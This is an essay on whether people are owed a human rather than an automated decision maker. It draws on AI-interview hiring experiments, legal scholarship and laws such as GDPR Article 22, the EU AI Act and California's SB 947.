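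*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), the largest study, involved applicants for real customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025 the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to three groups. It assigned 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The AI introduced itself as an AI. In every group a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer, and the AI told applicants this at the start. The experiment therefore compares AI and human interviewers rather than AI and human decision makers, although software had already screened out some online applicants who gave too little detail about themselves.

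Of the applicants assigned to a human interviewer, 8.70 percent got an offer, compared with 9.73 percent of those assigned to the AI, a 12 percent increase. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to stay for at least a month. The 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the people hired from this group were no less productive. Recruiters could make an offer to anyone who was good enough, so the roughly 400 extra offers in the AI group did not have to mean fewer offers for other applicants.

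One possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that the AI covered a median of nine topics and the recruiters five, partly because recruiters more often cut an interview short once an applicant seemed unsuitable. Many applicants therefore had more opportunity to describe their particular circumstances to the AI, which matters if people want an evaluator to consider those circumstances. They also asked the AI fewer questions than they asked recruiters, so the employer may have learned more about them without their learning more about the employer.

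Applicants in the AI and human groups gave similar ratings. On a 10-point scale, the AI group rated their likelihood of recommending the firm at 8.97, and the human group at 8.84. The groups also gave similar answers about whether the interview was fair and whether the interviewer valued their time, which were the survey questions closest to the issue of respect. Applicants found the AI less natural, but 3.30 percent of the AI group felt that the recruiter had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 5.98 percent of the human group. Applicants accepted 92.1 percent of offers after an AI interview and 93.6 percent after a human interview, a difference that could be due to chance.

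Only 14 percent of the applicants invited to take the survey completed it, and people who disliked the AI enough to leave may have been less likely to answer. Applicants ended 5 percent of the AI interviews because they did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7 percent had technical problems. Reluctance may be greater elsewhere. In *Better Together* (2025), another study with real vacancies, only 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants invited to an AI interview completed it. Without a comparable group invited to talk to a person, we can't tell whether the others disliked the AI or just did not have 40 minutes for an interview.

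In Jabarian and Henkel's study, 78 percent of applicants who chose between a human and an AI interviewer picked the AI. Even among survey respondents who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65 percent had chosen it. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* lists perceived objectivity, a more standardised interview and convenience as possible reasons. Convenience may have mattered a lot, since the AI could interview people as soon as they received the invitation. The offer was also not entirely neutral, because if applicants did not choose in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted.

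After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG, which had supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job.

This experiment is compatible with Chun and colleagues' findings, because their participants rated AI as an evaluator, while the Filipino applicants knew that a person would evaluate them. People may not much mind a machine asking the questions as long as a person decides. That would fit the experiments on courts, but it remains a guess because the studies also differ in country, year and technology.

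### From feelings to claims

Even if better studies confirmed that people feel less respected when a machine evaluates them, that would not show that anyone has wronged them. Chun and colleagues measured a feeling when they asked participants whether an evaluation treated them with respect. Recognition respect depends on the decision maker, not on how the person being evaluated feels. For example, a charming clerk at a benefits office may make a claimant feel respected by chatting with her, without ever opening her file.

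The feeling can support a moral objection if we count it as a harm. If 10,000 applicants come away feeling like data points, that is a reason against the system that made them feel that way, even if they misunderstand how it works. A company that knows they feel this way and does not care also shows them some disregard. In public decisions the feeling can do further harm because, as *Fair governance with humans and machines* points out, people's sense of fair procedure affects whether they see government action as legitimate and obey the law.

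If the objection to automated decisions is only about how people feel, anything that makes them feel better answers it. A court could simply hire a judge to glance at each of the machine's recommendations. Anyone who thinks such human-washing cheats the defendant must believe that he is owed something more than a good feeling.

Another way is to treat the feeling as evidence that the treatment is wrong, much as pain is evidence of injury. This is reasonable if the feeling responds to whatever would make the treatment wrong. Reactions to hybrid courts cast doubt on that, because minimal scrutiny by a judge was enough to close the gap. Participants may have cared mainly that someone was responsible, and a judge who reviews a case briefly is still responsible for it. If so, their ratings support a claim to have someone answer for the decision, which is different from a claim to have someone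 consider the case.

Feelings can also rest on false beliefs. An applicant may feel slighted because she assumes that a model ignored her two years of night shifts. She has no complaint on that ground if the model took them into account. If it did ignore them, she has a good complaint, but it comes from the duty of consideration and would be just as good if she had felt nothing. Since beliefs of this kind explain much of the gap in both hiring and courts, the feeling adds less evidence than its strength suggests.

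Reactions do not always favour human evaluators, either. *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?* found that college students considered AI graders fairer than their teachers, apparently because they thought the AI more transparent. Few would conclude that students are entitled to a machine grader, but they may well be entitled to know how their teachers grade, and their preference suggests that teachers do not tell them enough. Applicants' preference for human recruiters could similarly point to information that employers leave out.

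A better experiment would give people a real stake in the outcome, show them that the human and the machine had equally good records, and give everyone the same decision for the same reasons. It would then tell half of them that a machine had decided. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia came closest to this design, but their cases were imaginary and their participants seem to have doubted the machine. If the people told about the machine still objected more, that would show that philosophers are not the only ones who hold the objection. People could still be wrong to make it, but critics could no longer fairly accuse its defenders of reading a theory into ordinary worries about mistakes.

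### If the dislike fades

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran their experiments in 2020 and 2021, before most people had talked to a language model. They suggest that the gap may shrink or disappear where algorithms are demonstrably more accurate. None of these studies followed the same people for years, so we do not know whether the gap will shrink. Applicants' choices in the Philippines stayed fairly stable, but they were tracked for only three months.

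If people's resentment of automated decisions faded, whether that weakened the moral objection would depend on why it faded. Suppose a hospital patient resents software that decides her place on a waiting list, but stops minding after she reads its record and sees it correct two mistakes in her file. Her objection was probably about mistakes. Another patient stops minding because three appeals have failed and resentment is tiring. He has learned only that complaining is useless, and his complaint may be as good as before. If both patients rated the software from 1 to 7 in a survey, their ratings could improve by the same amount. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to ask what the patients now believed about the software, and whether they would still want a person if they could have one without giving anything up.

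### What it means to choose the machine

The fact that 78 percent of applicants chose an AI interviewer does not show whether people have a claim to a human one. People can give up something they are entitled to, as most people convicted in American federal courts did when they pleaded guilty and gave up their right to a jury trial. But people also make choices where no such right exists, as when shoppers use a self-checkout instead of going to a cashier.

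It also concerns only the interview. A human still decided on these applicants, so they did not give up a claim to a human decision maker. We cannot infer how many would have given up that claim if offered a quicker answer.

A claim belongs to each person separately, so the majority cannot waive it for everyone else. If the about 2,800 applicants who asked for a human interviewer had a claim to one, the preferences of the other 10,000 did not cancel it, though they would make it cheaper to satisfy. A firm that needs human interviewers for only a fifth of its applicants can hardly say that providing them is impossible.

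A waiver also counts for less if giving or refusing it carries a hidden penalty. The applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a person, averaging 3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 for language, so an employer could treat the choice as a sign of ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi built from the same experiment. In the model, employers who use this information hire more accurately, but weaker applicants do worse than if their interviewer had been assigned at random, even when they know that their choice counts. A capable applicant who chose the AI because she could talk to it after her night shift might also be at a disadvantage. An employer could prevent this by hiding the choice from whoever makes the decision. PSG did this for its telephone interviews, where recruiters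 could not see whether an applicant had chosen the AI or the firm had assigned it.

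## When a human decision is worth its cost in errors

In the Philippine hiring experiment, applicants interviewed by a person were slightly less likely to get an offer than those who talked to the AI. Human attention can have a downside, which we overlook if we assume that people and machines are equally accurate. If a machine decides better than people do, giving everyone a human decision will produce more mistakes that people have to live with.

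Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the most systematic case against a right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* he focuses on decisions by public authorities to coerce people or give them benefits. People design and train every machine that makes such decisions, so a right to some human involvement would always be satisfied. Huq therefore takes the right to mean that a person decides after the machine has classified someone, and he examines four possible grounds for it.

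### Accuracy

Catherine Taylor's case seems to provide the clearest support for human review. Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq replies that on tasks both can do, machines often make fewer mistakes than humans. He cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that machine-led decisions could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20 to 10 percent. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a model that located defective water pipes because of community pressure, and the people who took over the choices found far fewer of them. Huq is troubled by mistakes that track race or sex, but he thinks less accurate humans can distribute their mistakes just as unfairly and will make more of them.

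Defenders of a right to a human decision can answer that we already give up some accuracy for other things we value. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Tasioulas points out that people value being tried by their peers even if a legal expert would make better decisions. This means that a loss of accuracy doesn't refute the right, although defenders still can't base the right on accuracy.

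Defenders of human judges can also question whether errors can be measured. Solove and Matsumi (2024) note in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that there is a correct answer to whether a defendant committed a crime, but not necessarily to how long his sentence should be, which depends on what punishment is for. If there is no correct sentence, a machine cannot be more accurate than a judge at choosing one. Even a prediction that he will reoffend is hard to check, because the sentence itself changes his chances of reoffending. This reply is much more convincing for sentencing than for Taylor's housing.

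### Taking part and giving reasons

A person may want to take part in a decision about her even if she cannot change it. Huq doubts that the law protects participation for its own sake, since most criminal defendants speak through lawyers. He also doubts that human decision makers show people more respect. A machine could spare a welfare claimant from having to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, find it easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged".

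But an agency may spare a claimant's feelings and still fail to respect her, like the benefits clerk who charms her without opening her file. Huq's point is still a reason not to force a human decision on people who would rather not have one.

Giving reasons can also change the result, as new information did for Taylor. Huq doubts that this justifies a general right, partly because people who override a machine often make its decisions worse. He regards the federal sentencing guidelines as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, suggests that people override badly partly because they mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore AI advice when it would help most.

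Appeals also attract people without a good case, such as the "Elizabeth Taylors" Huq imagines, whom the machine rightly refused. Some will win benefits that could have gone to people in need. Under many legal rules, only a fixed list of facts counts, so a claimant's new reasons also often make no difference. If the data leave out something that matters, Huq would rather improve the data, since correcting one case at a time could delay the wider fix.

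He adds that a mistake alone does not show that anyone has wronged Taylor, since criminal courts also accept some wrongful convictions. He focuses instead on whether the system that classified her was flawed. The comparison is fair up to a point. A court that convicts an innocent man after a fair trial may have done nothing wrong. But if he later proves that he was in hospital at the time of the crime, the state wrongs him by keeping him in prison while it works to make trials more reliable. The housing agency may likewise be blameless until Taylor shows that it has the wrong record. After that it owes her a prompt correction, because she needs housing this winter and improving the database by next year would not provide it.

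*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) goes further, suggesting that it may be questionable to automate a decision at all if the organisation cannot give people enough support to contest it. But this argument gives Taylor a claim only to a way of correcting the facts, which a machine could have provided by comparing her date of birth with the record and withdrawing the flag.

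### Reasons, evidence and effects on society

The third ground is that the state should give reasons and judge people as individuals. Huq observes that many official acts come without reasons, such as the Supreme Court's refusals to hear cases. Automated decisions do have reasons, which the designers supplied when they chose the system's goal and data. A defender can answer that when the Supreme Court declines a case, a lower court has usually explained its ruling, whereas a claimant who loses her income because of an automated decision may get no explanation from anyone. That is a good answer, but it supports a claim to an explanation, and it supports a claim to a human judge only in cases the designers did not foresee.

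Huq takes the complaint about statistics more seriously, and uses an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is. A friend believes it because she is looking at it. If they are wrong, the owner has merely been unlucky, but the friend may have something wrong with her eyes. Only her belief depends on what the screen actually shows. Punishing people on evidence like the owner's would not deter anyone, because the evidence would be the same whatever they did.

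Huq thinks individual evidence matters when the state assigns responsibility for the past, but he regards deterrence as the state's interest and not the individual's, which seems wrong. If a court may punish a man because of what similar people do, he cannot protect himself by obeying the law, and he has good reason to complain. Still, he needs a decision maker who looks at the evidence about him in particular. The judges in Shonubi did not do this, and Huq points out that a machine can have individual evidence too.

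The fourth ground is the effect on society. Human decision makers slow the state down, which may be good when it is choosing drone targets. They may also limit the power of organisations that hold everyone's data, and they let legal rules develop. Huq shares some of these concerns but doubts that individuals pressing their own cases are the right remedy. He suggests audits, or breaking up concentrations of power. One could reply that individual rights often protect public goods, as when defendants help preserve jury trials by insisting on them. That may be a reason to create a legal right even if the defendant has no claim of his own.

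### What Huq concedes

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The system must not rely on flawed data, must meet the industry's common standards of performance, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than calibration in statistics, which means, for example, that events a model gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* proposes enforcing such a right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman, because the people who complain are not representative of those the system has misjudged.

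This right applies only where machines are suitable decision makers. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq excludes decisions that involve "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments", and he accepts that many of the questions courts decide have a moral component. The more broadly one reads this exclusion, the more he concedes. A bail model may predict that a defendant has a 12 percent chance of missing his trial, but that prediction doesn't settle whether 12 percent is enough to lock him up. A benefits office may have to decide whether a man had good reason to refuse a job 40 miles from his sick wife. If a person has to make every decision with a moral element, machines are left with few consequential decisions, which is most of what Huq's opponents wanted.

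He could answer that officials can settle many moral questions in advance, for instance by fixing the level of risk that justifies detention. The exclusion would then cover only cases that raise a new moral question, as the case of the man with the sick wife might. This position is close to the claim that people are owed access to someone with authority when the rules leave a question open.

Huq concedes less in principle, because he excludes moral judgments only because he thinks machines are bad at them. In 2020 he expected that to remain true for the foreseeable future. Current language models can produce long arguments about whether the man's refusal was reasonable. If their judgments turned out to be better than officials', Huq would have no reason to keep the exclusion. Weizenbaum's argument about wisdom would likewise no longer apply if machines acquired it. Anyone who thinks a person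 should judge the man's reasons, however good the machine is, needs a different argument.

### A better decision, or more control

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese agrees with Huq. He thinks the question is whether a human or a machine decides better, and he expects people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions. Some people already wait years for a human decision in administrative cases. He also mentions eBay, where customers who have used the automated dispute system are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute.

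The satisfaction of eBay customers shows only that people like quick refunds. More importantly, Coglianese's argument depends on what makes a decision better. Counting only accuracy would assume what defenders of human judgment deny, and Coglianese follows Huq in also counting due process, privacy and equality. Defenders can then ask to add proper consideration by a fellow human to the list, and argue that this sometimes makes a human decision better.

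Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, examines the motivations for the right to a human decision under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, from accuracy to dignity, in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026). He concludes that the right has failed on all of them, and would replace it with ways of fostering human agency "before, after, and above the loop", instead of relying on a person inside the automated process. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) had already called Article 22 an "unenforceable second-class right" in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*.

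A legal right can fail even if the moral claim behind it is sound. Failing to enforce a law against bribery doesn't make bribery acceptable. If a company complies with Article 22 by paying an employee to click "approve" 400 times a day, that does nothing for anyone's dignity, but a stricter right might protect it. To refute the moral claim, one would have to show that dignity is no better protected when a person really does judge the case. In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley argues that dignity should guide how courts interpret the European right to a fair trial, including by protecting people from dehumanisation.

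The abstract of a talk at the University of Oxford takes a middle position. It describes justifying a right to a human decision as surprisingly complicated, "though not impossible", and warns that the right may commit us to more than we expected. For example, if dignity requires careful human attention, the parole board that spent two minutes on each file also failed to meet that requirement.

### Ten thousand benefit claims

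Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims for a benefit. Its caseworkers decide 90 percent of claims correctly, and a machine would decide 94 percent correctly. The agency could assign all the claims to caseworkers, assign them all to the machine, or let claimants choose. If claimants could choose, 2,000 would ask for a caseworker.

| Arrangement | Caseworkers' errors | Machine's errors | Total errors |
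|---|---|---|---|
| The machine decides every claim | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 2,000 claimants choose a person | 200 | 480 | 680 |
| Caseworkers decide every claim | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Requiring a human decision for everyone therefore means 400 more errors, while offering a choice means 80 more. Suppose 6,000 of the claimants are entitled to the benefit, and each decision maker is equally accurate with entitled and unentitled people. If caseworkers decide every claim, they wrongly refuse 240 more people than the machine would and wrongly pay 160 more. If the 2,000 who choose a person are a typical mix, there are 48 more wrongful refusals and 32 more wrongful payments.

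A claimant who is entitled to a benefit and chooses a human decision raises her risk of being wrongly refused from 6 to 10 percent. She may think that is worth it, and the risk is mostly hers to take. But if the law requires a human decision for everyone, many of the additional 240 people wrongly refused will be claimants who would have preferred the machine. Human decisions produce one additional error for every 25 cases. It would be hard to justify that error to a woman who lost $9,000 a year because of it by saying that 24 other people appreciated a caseworker's attention.

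Offering a choice can also cost other people money. An unentitled claimant has a 10 percent chance of being paid if a caseworker decides and only a 6 percent chance if the machine does, so he, like Elizabeth Taylor in Huq's example, has a reason to ask for a person. If all 2,000 claimants who asked for one were unentitled, the 80 additional errors would all be wrongful payments, at the expense of taxpayers or other claimants.

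Waiting may do more harm than the errors. Suppose the claims all arrive at once, the machine can decide them the same day, and the caseworkers can decide 100 a week. If caseworkers decide every claim, they need 100 weeks, and claimants wait about 50 weeks on average, including the 5,400 entitled people whose claims are eventually approved. If only 2,000 claimants choose a caseworker, they wait about ten weeks on average, and everyone else gets a decision the same day.

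Having people decide some cases can also prevent errors, if the cases are chosen well. Suppose 500 of the claimants have rare illnesses, and the machine is right about 80 percent of them while the caseworkers are right about 88 percent. Sending those 500 claims to caseworkers would prevent 40 errors, so human judgment would reduce accuracy only in the other cases.

### Waiver and unequal access

If people have a claim to a human judge, it makes sense to let them choose a machine instead, because the holder of a claim can waive it. Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, would preserve people's right to a human judge unless they have given "freely and fully informed consent" to a machine's decision. Vos, Master of the Rolls and one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, thinks many litigants may agree. A machine could decide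 their case in minutes at little or no cost, while a judge might take months or years.

But long waits also make consent less free. A claimant with savings can wait ten weeks for a caseworker, but one who will lose her flat next Friday cannot. It is sensible for her to accept an automated decision, but she hardly gives up a human one willingly. If many people are in her position, human decisions will go mainly to the well-off. Psyche raises a similar concern about appeals against predicted exam grades, and adds that pupils with unfairly high predictions keep their grades.

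In the benefits example, the poorer claimants would get the more accurate decisions, so it isn't obvious that they are worse off. If a human decision is just a comfort, it is no great injustice that some people go without. But if the agency owes one to every claimant who wants it, access cannot depend on who has enough savings to wait. People who believe the agency owes this should then be willing to pay for it, for example by having the agency give claimants a provisional benefit while they wait for a caseworker. Paying 2,000 people $100 a week for ten weeks would cost $2 million, some of which the agency could recover from later awards.

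One person's waiver of a human judge is not always enough. If a landlord wants a quick decision from a machine and the tenant wants a judge, the landlord cannot waive the tenant's claim. In a criminal case, the victim and the public also have an interest in how the court reaches its decision, so the defendant's consent may not be enough to let a machine decide.

### Four kinds of decision

Any claim to a human decision can be outweighed, so it may justify less accurate decisions in one field but not in another.

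| Decision | What is at stake | Does it condemn the person? | Existing relationship | Prediction or moral judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | A home or a business, often with other lenders available | No | Often none | Mostly prediction |
| Benefits | Income to live on | Only in cases of fraud | The state and someone who depends on it | Mostly rules and facts |
| Medical coverage | Health, sometimes life | No | An insurer or public scheme and its member | Both |
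| Criminal punishment | Liberty | Yes | The state and someone subject to its laws | Mostly moral judgment |

The claim to a human decision is weakest for credit. A lender mainly wants to know whether the borrower will repay, and does not accuse her of anything by refusing. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), UK law now permits most consumer credit decisions to be fully automated by default, as long as people can obtain information, make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. The law treats predictions of reoffending the same way, because the rule depends on the type of personal data involved. But a wrong prediction of reoffending could deprive someone of his freedom, so the two kinds of decision seem to call for different rules.

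People depend more heavily on benefits, but much of the work of deciding them is arithmetic. AI already decides the amount of some pensions and benefits, and people generally do not object, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*. A pensioner gains little from having a person multiply her years of contributions by a fixed rate.

An accusation of fraud is different. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS labelled 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and Psyche reports that about 85 percent of these accusations were false. When people worked with the system, about 44 percent were still false. Even a more accurate system would leave a problem, because a finding of fraud accuses a claimant of lying, not just of failing to qualify. Someone should have considered whether she meant to deceive or just misread the form. She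 can therefore have a much stronger claim to a human decision when an agency accuses her of fraud than when the same agency refuses her benefits.

An insurer's or public scheme's decision about whether to pay for a treatment can be a matter of life and death. A patient who has paid premiums for years also has a relationship with her insurer that the warehouse applicant never had with the company. But whether a drug will help her is a prediction, and she has good reason to want the most accurate one, whether it comes from a person or a machine. It is a moral question whether a one-in-ten chance of another year of life justifies spending $90,000 from a fund that other patients need. The scheme can answer it with a general rule, but if it refuses her and the rule did not anticipate her situation, she has a strong claim to a person's judgment. She has no such interest in waiting nine days for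 someone to confirm an approval.

The claim to a human judge is strongest in criminal punishment. The state takes away a person's liberty and blames him for what he did, and he cannot go to a competitor. By sentencing a man to twelve years instead of four, a judge tells him and his victim how seriously the community takes his crime. A machine can produce the number, but someone with the authority to speak for the community has to mean it. A judge who has not weighed the case herself cannot stand behind the difference between four years and twelve, even if the guilty verdict already condemns the man and she sincerely denounces his crime while reading out a machine's figure. We plausibly owe it to people not to blame them more severely than anyone has judged they deserve.

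Sentencing is also where it is hardest to show that human judges make more errors than a machine would, because a case may have no single correct sentence. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* compares human and AI judges by whether they can make legitimate decisions, not only by whether they improve on current practice. Human sentencing still has drawbacks, as the growing differences between federal judges showed. But a court could use a machine to alert judges to such differences and still let them decide the sentence.

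The question of guilt is harder because it does have a right answer. Suppose juries convict three of every 100 innocent defendants and a machine would convict only one. Using juries alone would mean two more wrongful convictions, and it is hard to believe that being judged by fellow humans is worth that. But the law could require both to agree before anyone is convicted. At most one innocent defendant in 100 would be convicted, and nobody would go to prison unless other people had judged him guilty. More guilty people would go free, but criminal courts already accept that when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

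## What kind of human involvement would satisfy the claim

Requiring a jury and a machine to agree before anyone goes to prison is a demanding form of human involvement. Most laws on automated decisions only let people request a human reviewer or forbid organisations from leaving certain decisions entirely to machines, and they specify little about what the human has to do.

### Contesting, opting out and excluding machines

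*The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examines three forms of the right: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of automated decisions in advance, and a law that keeps machines out of some decisions entirely. The paper lists China, Canada, the European Union and the African Union among those that have endorsed a right to a human decision.

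Each form of human involvement serves different moral arguments. Suppose a city uses a model to allocate supported housing, and the model refuses a man of 58 because it has counted his brother's income as his. If he can contest the refusal, an official can hear him and correct the mistake, which serves the duty of consideration. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* points out that contesting a decision also gives people some agency when an organisation applies a blanket rule to them. But it does not help someone who thinks a machine should never have judged him, because the machine has already done so by the time he can contest the decision.

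A right to opt out meets that complaint. It also fits the idea that organisations owe each person a human decision, which the person may insist on or waive. But someone who doesn't know that a model will process their application cannot opt out.

Excluding machines suits arguments that do not depend on what the individual wants. If citizens govern themselves partly by serving on juries, one defendant who would prefer a machine cannot decide for everyone else. But exclusion forces a human decision on people who would rather not have one, so it needs a stronger justification.

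| Form of the right | When a person gets involved | Arguments it serves best | People it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting | After the machine has decided | Consideration and the correction of mistakes | Those who do not complain |
| Opting out | Before anyone has decided | Respect, as a claim that each person can waive | Those who do not know about the machine or cannot wait |
| Excluding machines | In every case | Self-rule, and the condemnation of wrongdoing | Those who would prefer the machine |

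### From French law to the SCHUFA case

Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* traces the legal right to France's data protection act of 1978. The act barred courts from basing a decision that assesses a person's behaviour, even in part, on an automated profile of their personality. Public offices and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for their decision. The stricter rule therefore applied to courts, where the moral case for excluding machines is strongest.

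The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 turned the French rule into an individual right to opt out. Article 22 of its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A borrower whose bank relies on the contract exception can therefore contest an automated decision but cannot opt out of it.

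It is unclear whether contesting an automated decision must lead to a human one. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes several possibilities. At one extreme, a person decides the case again without the algorithm's help. At the other, someone who contests the decision without also asking for human intervention gets a new decision that involves no human. The man refused housing might accept an automated decision if the city first removed his brother's income from his file, but someone who wants another person to consider his reasons would not.

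The word "solely" creates another difficulty, since a company might escape Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score, and said that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would have a duty to explain the score, and it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

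The court also read Article 22 as prohibiting significant automated decisions unless an exception applies, whether or not anyone invokes the article. It sensibly focused on what determined the result rather than who signed the letter, but it did not say how much reliance on a score counts as drawing "strongly" on it. A bank that refuses 99 percent of applicants with low scores presumably draws strongly on the score, while one that refuses 60 percent may be treating it as one consideration among several.

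### Permission with safeguards

Britain has moved from barring solely automated decisions towards letting people contest them. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant decisions to be solely automated, subject to the safeguards that now apply to consumer credit, and keeps stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The act counts a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so a company should not be able to avoid the safeguards by having an employee approve everything unread. *Unequal Uncertainty* observes that British law and policy treat meaningful human involvement as a primary safeguard when people decide with the help of AI. If that involvement does not protect anyone, the laws that depend on it may be inadequate.

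Article 86 of the EU's AI Act does not use the word "solely", so it can apply even if a person made the final choice. It covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Someone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This serves her claim to an explanation, but it does not entitle her to a new decision.

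The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Under the November 2025 proposal, the article would list the conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, instead of beginning with a person's right. It would also state that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision, which would make the contract exception much easier to use. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the present Article 22 still applies.

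### American courts and workplaces

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence but set conditions for using COMPAS risk scores. A judge may consult the score, but it may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also warn judges that the method is secret and that studies have questioned whether it treats minority offenders fairly.

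These conditions assume that judges who know the score's weaknesses will be able to give it no more weight than it deserves. A judge might intend to impose three years, see a high score, impose five, and then cite the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record. The court could accept those reasons for a five-year sentence, even though the judge had added two years because of the score.

American rules on employment are developing state by state. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions, but it does not require a human reviewer. California went further on 30 September 2026, when its governor signed Senate Bill 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision, according to Xinhua's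 *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

The law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and does not cover hiring. A broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring and promotion, according to HR Dive. The law will give a warehouse supervisor in California some protection against dismissal by a machine, but none to a rejected applicant for her job. One argument for the distinction is that the supervisor already has a relationship with the company and may have signed a lease relying on her salary.

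Her protection depends on what counts as corroboration. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the reviewer may use the data behind the system's output or other relevant information. Suppose the system recommends dismissing her because her scanner recorded 50 idle minutes on each of six shifts, but the scanner's battery kept failing. A reviewer who checks the scanner's log will find the same idle minutes and may consider them corroborated. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Legislature analysed, required an "independent investigation". That would have given the reviewer more reason to ask the supervisor what had happened. CDF Labor Law, which advises employers, still expects reviewers to consult personnel files and interview witnesses, but a company in a hurry may decide that the law requires less.

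The supervisor also has little power to enforce her right, even though the employer seems to owe this duty to each worker. Workers cannot sue under the law, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026). Public officials enforce it, and they can seek her reinstatement or a penalty of $500. A union can also waive the law on its members' behalf if its contract with the employer offers certain other protections.

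### A new human right?

Yuval Shany, an international lawyer, thinks a right to a human decision is on its way to becoming a human right. People would then have it whatever their nationality or conduct, and states would have to protect them from companies as well as from officials. In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers have supported new human rights with moral claims, an analysis of the problem that the right would solve, and broad political support.

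Supporters of this right raise moral concerns, including arbitrary power, discrimination and dignity, about the rapid spread of AI into more areas of life. They have said less about political backing, but Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, expects them to say more as the right spreads. China has given people a right to reject some solely automated decisions since 2021, and an African Union convention containing a similar right came into force in 2023. Support can also disappear, as with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which promised human alternatives but which Shany describes as "now-abandoned".

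Shany presents these criteria as mostly descriptive, and they do not show that automated decisions wrong anyone. Governments could all endorse a right because it sounds reassuring and requires little of them. They also endorse different rights under the same name. A modernised Council of Europe convention protects people from solely automated decisions made "without having his or her views taken into consideration". An agency might claim to satisfy that by having a language model take account of a claimant's letter. The claimant would then have a right to be heard, but not necessarily by a human.

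Shany offers a more direct moral argument in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*. The power to decide someone's fate implies a hierarchy, so letting machines decide may suggest that they rank above people. Being able to opt out, or to challenge the decision before a human, reaffirms people's standing. However, a driver can lose his licence because of a speed camera without anyone concluding that the camera outranks him, since drivers understand that the state has the power and the camera is its instrument. The argument is more convincing when officials say they cannot change what the computer has decided, because then the machine does seem to be in charge. It therefore supports having a person who can overrule the machine, which many reviewers in practice cannot do.

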